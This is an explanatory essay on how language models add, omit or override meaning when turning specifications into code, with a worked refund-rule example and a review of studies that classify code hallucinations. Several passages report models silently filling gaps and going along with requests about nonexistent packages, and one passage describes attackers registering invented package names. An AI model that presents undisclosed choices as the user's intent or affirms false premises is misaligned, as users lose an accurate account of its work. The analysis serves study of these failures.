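# Hallucinated semantics when language models translate specifications into code

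## What a faithful translation of a specification is

A specification is any statement of what a program or document must do or say, from one English sentence to a formal grammar. For most of the history of computing, people translated specifications into programs themselves. Large language models now do much of this work. Their output usually runs and looks sensible, but it can contain meaning that the specification neither states nor implies, presented as if it came from the specification. "Hallucinated semantics" is a descriptive name for this failure.

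Unfaithful translation mostly starts with gaps in the specification. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that generating code straight from text removes the intermediate steps at which people used to clear up ambiguity, and that a model with an incomplete specification may fill the gap instead of asking. Such gaps are older than AI. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* observes that programmers have long built on other people's code after reading little more than a short description of it. Those programmers were guessing how the code would behave, whereas a model that fills a gap is guessing what the human wants.

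### A refund rule and two programs

Suppose the owner of a shop gives a model this rule: "An order cancelled within 14 days, day 14 included, is refunded in full. Gift cards are refunded as store credit." The model returns a program that takes the details of a cancelled order and answers with money, store credit or a refusal. On inspection, the program

- (a) tests for fewer than 14 days, so that a customer who cancels on day 14 gets nothing;
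- (b) counts the days from delivery;
- (c) refuses customers who have had three earlier refunds;
- (d) has no branch (no separate set of instructions) for gift cards.

A second program, generated from the same rule, (e) allows 30 days, a more familiar refund period.

The wrong comparison in (a) is a slip, a mistranslation of something the rule states explicitly. Counting from delivery is a silent assumption, an undisclosed choice the model makes where the specification is open. The refusal in (c) is an unsupported addition, since the rule contains nothing about a customer's history. The missing branch in (d) is an omission, a requirement in the specification with no counterpart in the output. The 30 days in (e) are a prior override, in which the model replaces what the specification says with the familiar version it learned in training. These names are not standard, and other writers use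 different ones for much the same categories.

### Intent, behaviour and the oracle

Intent is what the person who wrote the specification wanted, which the text may state only in part. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program that a model typically writes returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings of "remove duplicates", but the user can't see from the program that the request was ambiguous.

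A program's behaviour is what it does, not how its code looks. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe testing as applying a stimulus and observing the response. For the refund program, the stimulus is a cancelled order with its dates, and the response is the money, the credit or the refusal. A response in their sense can also include running time and power consumption, so what counts as a difference in behaviour depends partly on what the tester chooses to observe.

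An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a test suite (a set of inputs with the expected results), a reference program or a person. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. In Barr and colleagues' formal definition, an oracle may give no verdict on some inputs, and the refund rule is an oracle of this kind. It gives a clear verdict on an order bought and delivered on the same day and cancelled five days later. It gives none on an order that was slow to arrive, because it doesn't specify the day on which the count begins. When no written oracle gives a verdict, a person has to decide. Lahiri likewise points out that only the user can confirm that a specification is correct. So only the shop owner can settle (b), and the owner can hardly do that without knowing that the question came up.

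A specification is underspecified when several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a text for a programming course, has a good small example: a function that must return a position at which a given value occurs in a list. If the value occurs twice, one program returns the earlier position, another returns the later one, and both are correct. The text pictures a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs. Each program is a point inside the region or outside it, and whoever writes the program picks the point. (When a model picks, a further worry is semantic collapse, in which repeated samples all behave alike although the specification allows several behaviours; *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) investigates it.)

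MIT treats this openness as mostly healthy because the implementer stays free to improve the program later and users are warned not to rely on anything they were not promised. That seems right for positions in a list, but it is much harder to accept when the open point decides who gets their money back and the author of the rule never meant to leave it open.

The region also shows why satisfying a specification is weaker than translating it faithfully. A program that counts from delivery lies inside the region. So does one that pays every refund correctly and also emails each customer a discount code, because nothing in the rule covers email. A check that tests only whether the program breaks the rule will pass both.

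### Sorting behaviours with S and A

A simple frame makes the difference easier to see. Let S be the statements in the specification, A the assumptions that someone has declared, and b one behaviour of the program, put as a sentence ("a customer who cancels on day 20 gets a refund"). The sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left. Provided that S and A do not conflict, exactly one of these holds:

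1. b follows from the specification alone (S ⊢ b).
2. b follows from the specification together with the declared assumptions, though not from the specification alone (S, A ⊢ b).
3. b contradicts them (S, A ⊢ not b).
4. None of the above. Then b is residue, the part of the output that neither the specification nor any declared assumption explains.

This check works back from the program, so it can miss whatever the program lacks. A second check has to start from S and look in the program for a counterpart to each requirement. Trace links, which record the connection between a requirement and the code that implements it, help with this second check. In this framing, a translation is faithful when every behaviour of the program follows from S, or from S with assumptions that a person has accepted, and every requirement has a counterpart in the program.

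The frame is an aid to exposition, not a published theorem. The closest published work comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to determine what software should do. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) consider the software for a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the software cannot detect entry. It can only register coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock it. Connecting what the software does to what the zoo wants requires facts about the turnstile, such as the fact that a visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier. Jackson and Zave insist that a developer who relies on such facts must write them down.

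Godfrey, Berry and Trefler's course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), present the resulting formula as D, S ⊢ R, which means that domain knowledge D and specification S together guarantee the requirement R. Their example is a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. Such a light prevents collisions only if drivers obey it, so D must include the assumption that they do.

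In the refund frame, A does a job like D's, but D consists of facts about the domain, while "count from delivery" is a wish. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions, puts domain knowledge in the indicative mood and requirements in the optative, the grammatical mood of wishes. One can check whether drivers obey the lights by watching the junction, but checking "count from delivery" means asking the person whose wish it is supposed to be.

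### The refund programs in the frame

We have to add two assumptions to A before we can use the frame to sort anything, because the literal rule settles neither. The first is that a customer who cancels after day 14 gets no refund, as the rule only provides for refunds within the period. The second is that day 1 is the day after the count starts.

| | What the program does | An order that exposes it | Relation to S and A | Label |
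|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Tests for fewer than 14 days | Bought and delivered 1 March, cancelled 15 March: refusal | Contradicts S with A | Slip |
| (b) | Counts from delivery | Bought 1 March, delivered 6 March, cancelled 18 March: refund | Residue, until someone declares a starting day | Silent assumption |
| (c) | Refuses customers with three earlier refunds | Such a customer cancels on day 5: refusal | The refusal contradicts S; the check on past refunds is residue | Unsupported addition |
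| (d) | Has no gift card branch | A gift card, cancelled on day 5: money instead of credit, or no way to enter the card | The second sentence of S has no counterpart | Omission |
| (e) | Allows 30 days | Cancelled on day 20: refund | Contradicts S with A | Prior override |

Some of these verdicts are uncertain. If the shop counts the starting day as day 1, then day 14 falls thirteen days after the start, the test for fewer than 14 days accepts it, and (a) contains no slip. The verdict on (e) also depends on A. Without the assumption that refunds stop after day 14, a refund on day 20 contradicts nothing and would count as residue. "Prior override" is a claim about cause, which one program cannot establish. A 30 in the code might come from training or from some other error. To tell which, researchers would need to run experiments that change the number in the rule and observe what the model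 does.

Case (c) is both a contradiction and residue. The rule promises the refund regardless of the customer's history, so refusing a customer on day 5 contradicts it. The program refuses them because it keeps a running count of past refunds. Nothing in the rule calls for that count, so "slip" would be the wrong word. Changing one symbol fixes (a), but fixing (c) requires someone to notice that the program contains a company policy and ask where it came from. The emailed discount code is a purer example of residue because it doesn't contradict the rule.

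The omission in (d) shows why the second check is necessary. If the program pays out money for a gift card, a test with a gift card exposes the contradiction. But if the program has no way to record that an order involved a gift card, it has no gift card behaviour to examine, and somebody has to start from the sentence in the rule to find the hole. (That sentence is itself underspecified. It might be about gift cards that customers buy or about orders they pay for with one.)

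That leaves (b), where nothing in the code looks wrong. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines a silent assumption, which it calls an "implicit assumption", by three conditions: the prompt does not state the proposition, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce different observable behaviour on some permitted input. Counting from delivery meets all three. The rule names no starting day, the program counts from delivery, and counting from purchase would also satisfy the rule but change the result for the order from 1 March. That order was cancelled on day 12 after delivery, which earns a refund, and on day 17 after purchase, which does not.

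Models can make silent assumptions even in simple tasks. Wu finds four in a seven-line program that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote when asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, returns an empty list if there is no pair, and uses extra memory to run faster.

The refund for the order of 1 March is residue until someone names the starting day. Suppose that a reviewer, or the model itself, writes down "the program counts from delivery". If the owner accepts this, it joins A, and the refund follows from S with A. If the owner rejects it and declares that the count starts at purchase, the same refund contradicts S with A, and the program needs changing. In MIT's picture, the region of acceptable programs shrinks either way, though to different programs. Only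 what people know about the code has changed so far, not the code itself. A decision pin is a compact record of such a decision. It contains a named open question (when does the count start?), an input on which two readings of the question give different results (the order of 1 March), and the result a person chose.

This frame has limits. Entailment is less precise in English than in algebra, so two careful readers can disagree about what "follows" from the rule. Formalisation, which means rewriting an informal statement in a logic or language that a machine can check, gives "follows" an exact meaning, but whoever does the rewriting may introduce new assumptions. A program also has far too many behaviours for anyone to list. Finally, the frame gives no way to tell which residue matters. Nobody wants to approve every choice in a seven-line program, and the owner who cares a great deal about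 the starting day may not care how the program stores its dates.

### Where the word "hallucination" came from

According to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, the term "hallucination" first appeared in computer vision, where it described techniques that invent detail on purpose, such as adding fine detail to a low-resolution picture. In work on language, it came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

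Research on summarisation distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by journalists. They found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries, though that figure is dated because the systems were primitive by the standards of 2026. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. Ji and colleagues define the terms a little differently. In their definition, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic output. They also separate faithfulness, which is consistency with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

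On the later definitions, (a) and (e) are intrinsic, (b) is extrinsic, and (c) is partly both. The scheme does not cover omissions, since they leave no output to label. The comparison with summaries is imperfect, because an addition to a summary can be true. One system in the 2020 study correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London election that the article left undated, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions. Whether a shop counts from delivery, by contrast, depends on the owner's intent, which a model cannot recall from general knowledge, so a model that gets it right without asking has made a lucky guess. Researchers have also broadened the term "hallucination" in different ways when applying it to code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes calls to library functions that do not exist.

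## How an invented meaning differs from an ordinary bug

Writers who apply the word "hallucination" to code disagree about whether it includes ordinary bugs. The broadest definition covers almost any failure, while the narrowest excludes all five faults in the refund programs.

### Rival definitions

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, define a code hallucination as generated code that looks correct, and may even seem sensible, but cannot execute as expected or fails to meet its requirements. They define a code error more narrowly, as a problem that makes a program stop. Every error is therefore a hallucination, but some hallucinations, which they call "logic deviation", run without stopping and return the wrong result. Because Tian and colleagues detect hallucinations by running code on test cases with expected outputs, whether a silent assumption counts as a hallucination depends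 on the tests. Code that counts from delivery is a hallucination if a test expects the count to start at purchase, but it passes if no test involves a slow delivery.

Definitions this broad are still in use. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, counts as hallucinations both code that will not run and code that runs but departs from its requirements. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), an automotive case study, describes a scheme that ranges from missing brackets to code that diverges from the prompt, and adds that no taxonomy is generally accepted. Such definitions merge hallucinations with bugs, so it makes little sense to ask how the two differ.

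Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, distinguish hallucinations from other coding errors. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take those facts to be existing libraries (collections of ready-made code), the interfaces of those libraries, and any context the user supplied. A call to a function that the library lacks is therefore a hallucination, but a syntax error is not, because they regard it as equivalent to a grammatical mistake. The user's context could include the refund rule, and the 30-day period would then conflict with it. But they measure only four types of Python error, the sort that missing or misused library features produce, and the refund programs need not trigger any of them.

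Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, uses "hallucination" even more narrowly, for references to code that does not exist, and treats bugs and other mistakes separately.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates errors from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in, meaning the real algorithms and libraries it refers to. The debugger could fix an off-by-one boundary in a sorting program, so that fault is an error. Importing a library that nobody ever wrote is a hallucination, because no amount of debugging helps. On this test, the wrong comparison in the refund program is an error. The other faults are harder to classify, because dates and counts of past refunds do exist. But the paper also counts false claims in comments and explanations as hallucinations,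 so the 30-day program could be an error on its own and a hallucination when a comment above it reads "refund period as set by the shop".

| Definition | Missing bracket | Invented library function | Wrong comparison (a) | Undisclosed starting day (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a test expects a different day |
| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
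| Willison | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dasu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Only with a false claim attached |
| Hallucinated semantics | No | No | Disputable | Yes |

The last row differs from the others because a call to a nonexistent function has no behaviour, and so adds no meaning to the program. The wrong comparison is disputable because it sets the cut-off one day early, which, strictly, the rule never stated. Whether that makes it an invented meaning or an ordinary bug depends on how the two are defined.

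### Willison and Krycho on which mistakes matter

Willison argues that the real danger in generated code is mistakes that don't stop it from running, especially since that code tends to have good names, convincing comments and a tidy structure. Invented methods worry Willison less, although they have made some developers lose confidence in the whole technology. Running the code exposes an invented method at once, which isn't true of errors in prose, and tools that write and run code in a loop can correct it without help. To find the other mistakes, programmers can try the code out and see what it does, as they already do with each other's work.

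Chris Krycho replied about a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Krycho accepts the ranking but draws the opposite lesson, that losing confidence in the tool is the right response. Krycho argues that if a tool is wrong about something as basic as whether a function exists, which anyone can check without running the program, it will surely get subtler things wrong too. Krycho also objects to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a model works differently when it is wrong than when it is right.

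The two writers disagree mainly about what a visible failure is evidence of. Krycho's inference is reasonable, but it depends on whether visible and hidden mistakes tend to occur together, and neither writer offers data on that. The inference also becomes harder to use as tools improve, because an agent that repairs its invented methods before anyone sees them removes Krycho's warning sign without fixing the hidden mistakes.

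Contrary to Willison, Gao and colleagues argue in their review of code hallucinations that these are harder to detect than simple mistakes because models often produce them with high confidence. Their example does not support this claim. They contrast a misspelled print command with a call to a square-root function that the library lacks, but in Python either error stops the program when it is reached, even if the model's confidence misleads a reader.

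Willison's claim has an important exception. Attackers can register the package names that models invent, so that installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open-weight models for help with a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 responded as if it did. Across all their impossible requests, 43% of the hallucinations would compile and run, with false content only in a comment or the accompanying explanation.

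Willison's remedy of trying out the code also works less well on the refund program than it sounds. If the owner tests an order delivered on the day of purchase, the program gives the right answer whether it counts from purchase or delivery. The owner will catch the assumption only by thinking of a slow delivery, and anyone who thinks of that has already realized that the choice of start date matters.

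### Four proposed differences

Calling an invented meaning a correct implementation of the wrong thing is informative only when there is some independent reason to suspect a coherent alternative behind the code, because every program correctly implements something. The description fits the 30-day program, which handles its dates correctly but has the wrong number in it. It also fits the check on past refunds, and counting from delivery if the owner meant purchase. It doesn't fit the missing gift card branch, where nothing was implemented. But it can be made to fit the wrong comparison, since testing for fewer than 14 days correctly implements a 13-day rule. Many shops allow 30 days and hardly any advertise 13, so the 30-day rule looks like a substitution and the 13-day rule looks like a slip, though this is a guess about causes.

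Many ordinary bugs are as hard to notice as invented meaning. None of the five faults needs to crash the program or fail a test, and the wrong comparison goes unnoticed until somebody cancels on exactly day 14. A tester who works from the rule, and assumes that refunds stop after day 14, can write a test that exposes the wrong comparison, the check on past refunds, the missing branch or the 30 days. The same tester cannot write one that exposes counting from delivery, because the rule doesn't determine whether the slow order of 1 March can be refunded until someone chooses a starting day.

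If the owner asks the same model to write the tests, and the model counted from delivery in the program, its test may well require a refund for that order too, so the two will agree. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated bug repair, found generated tests that matched the model's own repair but not what the developer intended. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found that tests written after faulty code caught 14% of faults, against 25% for tests written independently of it. Those faults included anything that made a program return a wrong answer, so the effect is not limited to misread specifications. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* also found 46 cases in which tests reached the faulty code but lacked the boundary value, setting or combination of inputs needed to expose the fault. A test suite that never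 tries day 14 would miss the wrong comparison in the same way. Tests written by the same model could miss any of the five faults, but will not necessarily do so.

The remaining candidate is the repair. A programmer can fix the wrong comparison and the 30 days without asking anyone, because the rule gives the correct number. The programmer can also delete the check on past refunds, although a careful one might first ask whether the owner wants some protection against abuse. Counting from delivery can't be corrected until the owner decides which date to count from. The gift card branch also needs a decision, because the sentence about gift cards is underspecified. *Project Prometheus* (2026) describes repair agents in the same position. An agent told to "handle edge cases for dates" has to guess whether the program should return nothing, report an error or use a default.

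So the faults that need a decision do form a real class, but it consists of silent assumptions and some omissions. It excludes the prior override, which is the most striking kind of invented meaning and one of the easiest to fix once noticed. The categories "ordinary bug" and "invented meaning" overlap, and an example of one may differ from an example of the other by a single character of code.

### The comparison with a compiler

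Some people who build software with AI expect programmers to stop reading code altogether, much as most of them stopped reading assembly language once C and its successors replaced it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post from the security company Trail of Bits, disputes the analogy. A compiler can translate source code into machine instructions in many ways, but it must preserve what the source code means, and if it doesn't, it has a bug. A language model offers no such guarantee, and the same prompt may produce different code the next time.

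The post's best example is a one-line C function that takes an integer n and returns n + 1. Its author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, leading models of late 2025, to translate it into Python. All three returned the obvious Python version, and none pointed out that the two functions differ when n is the largest value a C integer can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most machines. Adding one to that value overflows, and C leaves the result undefined, so the number might wrap round to a negative value, or the program might crash or do something else entirely. Python integers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

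Trail of Bits concludes that the semantics have changed, which is slightly too strong. C doesn't define the result when the function overflows, and the Python function matches the original wherever C does define one. If the C function is the specification, the translation's behaviour at overflow is an unstated assumption rather than a contradiction. Trail of Bits argues more convincingly that nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what the C programmer intended. If another part of the program relies on the number wrapping round, the translation breaks that program, and a translator couldn't tell this from the one-line function alone.

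A C compiler also fills the same kind of gap without asking, but the C programmer can consult a published standard that identifies overflow as undefined. Nobody has written a list of the cases that the refund rule leaves undefined. This difference seems more important than determinism, which Trail of Bits emphasizes. The three models all produced the same function with the same undisclosed choice, and a model that always counted from delivery would be deterministic but no more faithful to the rule.

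Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what it would take for a model to earn the comparison. In their language, people write only formal specifications, and a model writes the code. Before anyone gets a program, the model must prove that the specification allows exactly one output for each input. Write pre(x) for "x is a permitted input" and q(x, o) for "output o satisfies the specification on input x". The central condition is then

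for all x, o₁ and o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂.

Each input can have at most one acceptable output. Every permitted input must also have at least one, which rules out specifications that contradict themselves. To specify the largest number in a list, for example, a programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. Only one number fits, so the model chooses only how to compute it. A separate verifier checks the proofs and the code.

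A direct transcription of the refund rule would fail the central condition. "Refund" and "refusal" are both acceptable outputs for the order of 1 March, so the owner would have to name a starting day before getting any program. The rule also doesn't cover cancellations after day 14, which would cause a similar failure. The drawback is that somebody must write the rule formally, and if that person writes "delivery" where the owner meant "purchase", every proof will still succeed.

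### People misread requirements too

A sceptic may say that "hallucinated semantics" is a new name for an old requirements error, because programmers were building the wrong thing from vague instructions long before language models existed, and much of the evidence supports this view. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises Lutz's 1993 analysis of the safety-related software errors that engineers found while testing two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

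People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written from one specification. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than expected. *reliability via n version programming* (2026) recounts that other researchers replicated the result. The shared specification may have been part of the cause.

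Research on bugs in generated code supports the sceptical view that an invented meaning is an ordinary bug. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) classified the faults of three early models (Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder) and surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers about the categories. Respondents judged misread prompts and missed corner cases to be the faults most like those of human programmers, and one said they would have forgotten the same corner case. They found calls to undefined functions unlike human work, but a code editor or a first run tends to expose those faults. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and also found that most categories of bug occur in handwritten code. It treats hallucination as a possible cause of bugs, not a type of bug, and few of the studies it reviewed had tried to establish the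 cause. Trail of Bits goes further and calls introducing a bug and misinterpreting a prompt "really the same thing".

The objection is right about the kind of error, since nobody could tell from the code whether a person or a model had decided to count from delivery. The remaining difference is in how the decision gets made. A human developer who receives an unclear requirement typically notices and asks, according to *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), but *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that code models went ahead without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 63% comes from earlier research on older models and the statement about people describes normal practice, not a measurement. Also, a programmer who overlooks the gap will not ask either, and a model can ask when instructed to.

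Invented meanings also differ from ordinary bugs in scale, and better models won't obviously reduce that difference. Lahiri accepts that the intent gap has always existed, but argues that AI widens it in practice, because models produce code faster than people can review it and the code looks right. Human programmers also settle many ambiguities through conversation and knowledge of the business. A programmer who counted from delivery might have done so because the owner once mentioned that parcels arrive late. A model given only the rule's two sentences has to rely on what other refund programs do.

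## What hand classification of generated code shows

In 2024, several research groups read large numbers of model-generated programs and classified the faults, which is one way to learn what models invent. They used benchmarks, which are public collections of programming tasks with tests and usually a correct reference program. Most of the models they studied are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers still build on the categories, although these do not fully cover invented meaning.

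### Four studies from 2024

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, had annotators mark every place where a program plainly conflicts with its task, with itself or with general knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, did much the same for functions from real projects. Tian and colleagues, whose definition of hallucination covers almost any failure, ran the code and grouped the ways it failed. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, read only programs that compiled but crashed or failed a test, and then looked for the causes.

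| Study | Tasks | Models | Material | How labels were settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 164 short Python problems (HumanEval) and 460 functions from real Python and Java projects (CoderEval) | Two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 | 3,120 programs, with 1,212 hallucinations in 1,134 of them | Two annotators per program; kappa between 0.76 and 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 230 Python functions from CoderEval | GPT-3.5, CodeGen, PanGu-α, DeepSeekCoder, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 | Ten programs per task and model, 13,800 in all | Three volunteers, then discussion; no measure of agreement |
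| Tian and colleagues | 699 problems from APPS, a set of contest-style exercises | 17, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku | 8,883 samples | Test runs; the team agreed on categories by discussion |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,268 Python and Java problems (HumanEval-X and MBXP) | GPT-4, Qwen2.5-Coder | Programs that compiled but failed | Four authors discussed each mistake; a fifth settled disputes |

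(Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.)

Liu and colleagues found that 39.6% of hallucinations conflicted with the task, 34.9% with general knowledge and 25.5% with other parts of the same program. They divided these three groups into 12 categories, and three were by far the largest: behaviour that contradicts the task (35.4%), wrong use of a library or of the project's own code (26.0%) and undefined variables (16.9%).

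Zhang and colleagues found similar proportions, with 43.5% for conflicts with the task, 31.9% with general knowledge and 24.6% with the surrounding project. Their eight subtypes are violated functional requirements (36.7%), misused interfaces (20.4%), wrong files, settings or connections (12.4%), undefined project code (11.3%), gaps in background knowledge (8.8%), neglected unstated needs such as security (6.9%), misused libraries (2.7%) and an incompatible environment (0.9%).

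The match between the two studies is less impressive than it looks because both used CoderEval's Python tasks and adapted the same three-way scheme from research on ordinary text. Their third groups also differ, since Liu and colleagues put undefined variables and useless code there, while Zhang and colleagues put missing files and settings there.

Tian and colleagues' benchmark, CodeHaluEval, has four types of hallucination, each with two subtypes. "Mapping" covers operations on the wrong type of data and attempts to read a list position or key that doesn't exist. "Naming" covers undefined variables and missing modules. "Resource" covers programs that run out of memory or exceed numerical limits. "Logic" covers wrong answers and output that collapses into repetition. Average hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4 to 62% for Gemma-7B. Tian and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks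 on which models hallucinated most often, so these rates are not estimates for everyday programming.

All 17 models had a rate of at least 78% on the samples chosen for "logic deviation", the subtype for programs that run but return a wrong result. Any of the five faults in the refund programs would count as logic deviation if a test exposed it. This makes it the subtype most likely to contain invented meaning, but Tian and colleagues sorted it least.

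Chen and colleagues classified these mistakes more finely, into 17 types. The most common were conditions that don't match the task (15.7%), missing conditions (14.2%), wrong mathematics (14.2%) and misused interfaces (10.8%).

### Four forms in real programs

None of these schemes sorts faults by where the unwanted meaning came from, but their examples include all four forms of interest here.

Zhang and colleagues describe a task that asks for a function to download a compressed archive from a given address, extract it to a given path and return that path. The generated program adds its own path through a folder called "archive", which the task doesn't mention. They classify this as a conflict over non-code resources because the path leads to a file that doesn't exist.

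*Omission.* Another task involves handling local time in a particular time zone. PanGu-α, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, wrote a function that ignores the time zone.

*Silent assumption.* Chen and colleagues report a task with the instruction "check if two words have the same characters". The model's program compared how often each letter occurs, but the tests required it to compare only which letters occur. The two readings give different results for "aab" and "ab", which use the same letters in different numbers. When Chen and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for "the same set of unique characters", the new program passed every test.

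Lahiri used "remove duplicates" as an example of an ambiguous request. GPT-4 received an unambiguous description, which asked it to remove all elements that appear more than once, but it removed only the extra copies. The function was named `remove_duplicates`, and when Chen and colleagues renamed it `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, GPT-4 wrote the correct program. The familiar meaning of the name apparently outweighed the description, which would make this an example of prior override. But the name was part of the prompt, so the specification contradicted itself, and a neutral name would make a cleaner test.

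Dasu and colleagues included a few requests that come closer to such a test. These were classic problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong, such as finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but only among stretches of even length. The models hallucinated on 5% of these requests, perhaps because the twist was hard to miss (the prompt had "EVEN" in capitals).

The categories correspond to the four forms only roughly:

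| Form | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Useless statements" if the extra code has no effect; otherwise no clear place | Often a conflict with the project | No clear place |
| Omission | Excluded | "Missing functionality" | "Missing condition" or "partial implementation" |
| Silent assumption | Mostly excluded, because it contradicts nothing explicit | Depends on the reference program | Any type of mistake, with a misleading specification as the cause |
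| Prior override | Conflict in behaviour or data | "Wrong functionality" | Any type of mistake, with a misleading function name or faulty training as the cause |

### One error under several labels

The program that ignores the time zone counts as a hallucination for Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues would not count it as one, because they treat code that meets only some of its requirements as an "incomplete implementation", which they class as an ordinary error. The two studies share a benchmark, so they could classify the same program in opposite ways.

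Another disagreement concerns a HumanEval task about a number sequence in which some terms depend on the term that comes after them. One program follows this rule literally, tries to read the next term before computing it, and crashes. Liu and colleagues say this program contains no hallucination, because its code agrees with the rule and the fault appears only when one reasons about the order of the steps. But the program fits Tian and colleagues' "structure access" hallucination, an attempt to read a list position that doesn't exist. Another program for the same task sets a starting term to 1 instead of the given 3, which Liu and colleagues do count as a hallucination.

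The number of programs counted as containing hallucinations depends heavily on the definition. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 1,962 programs failed their tests. Tian and colleagues' definition would count all of them, but 899 (46%) contained no hallucination by Liu and colleagues' standard. Another 71 programs passed every test although annotators had found a hallucination in them, and a method based on test results can't detect those.

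In Chen and colleagues' example of "incorrect math knowledge", the model's program relies on an unstated assumption rather than faulty mathematics. The task, as they print it, asks for the standard deviation of some data but doesn't say whether the data are a complete population or a sample. The program uses the standard formula for a population, which divides by the number of values. The expected answer uses the standard formula for a sample, which divides by that number minus one. For the values 2 and 4, the program returns 1 and the expected answer is about 1.41.

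### Invented names

Nonexistent packages and functions are the easiest faults to count because a reviewer can check them against a registry, the public list of published packages, without working out what the user wanted.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) made such a count for Rust in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. Rust is a language common in operating systems and browsers, and its packages are called crates. They collected 2,794 tasks from Stack Overflow, GitHub and descriptions of popular crates, and gave them to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programs contained 48,494 references to crates, of which 10,779 (22%) matched no crate on their list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 27%. Model size made no clear difference. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the largest model has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, but both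 had rates of about 20%.

The 22% overstates how often models invented a crate. In 45% of the mismatches, the program treated a module of Rust's standard library, such as `thread`, as a separate crate. Several of the most frequent "invented" names, including `tu32` and `thashset`, look like ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front. That letter may be left over from a tab character, in which case part of the count comes from errors in the extraction software. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software could misread some names.

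Attackers may register package names that a model has invented. In Rust, mentioning a package, called a crate, in a program doesn't download it. Somebody has to add it to a separate file that lists the project's dependencies, so the first result is usually a program that won't build. If a developer then adds the crate under its invented name, and an attacker has registered that name, the crate can run harmful code during the build, before the program itself starts.

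Hallucination rates are far higher when the user supplies the false name. When Dasu and colleagues asked models for help with packages that nobody had published, the models went along with 87% of requests for Rust and 94% for JavaScript. The models accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. Across all 270 of the study's trick requests, models hallucinated on 64% of those phrased as a routine job for internal documentation and 43% of those phrased as a learner's question.

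Invented interfaces, meaning functions or options that a real library doesn't offer, are nearly as easy to find. Zhang and colleagues show a program by CodeGen that calls Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time, with an option named `year`. No such option exists, so the program stops at that line.

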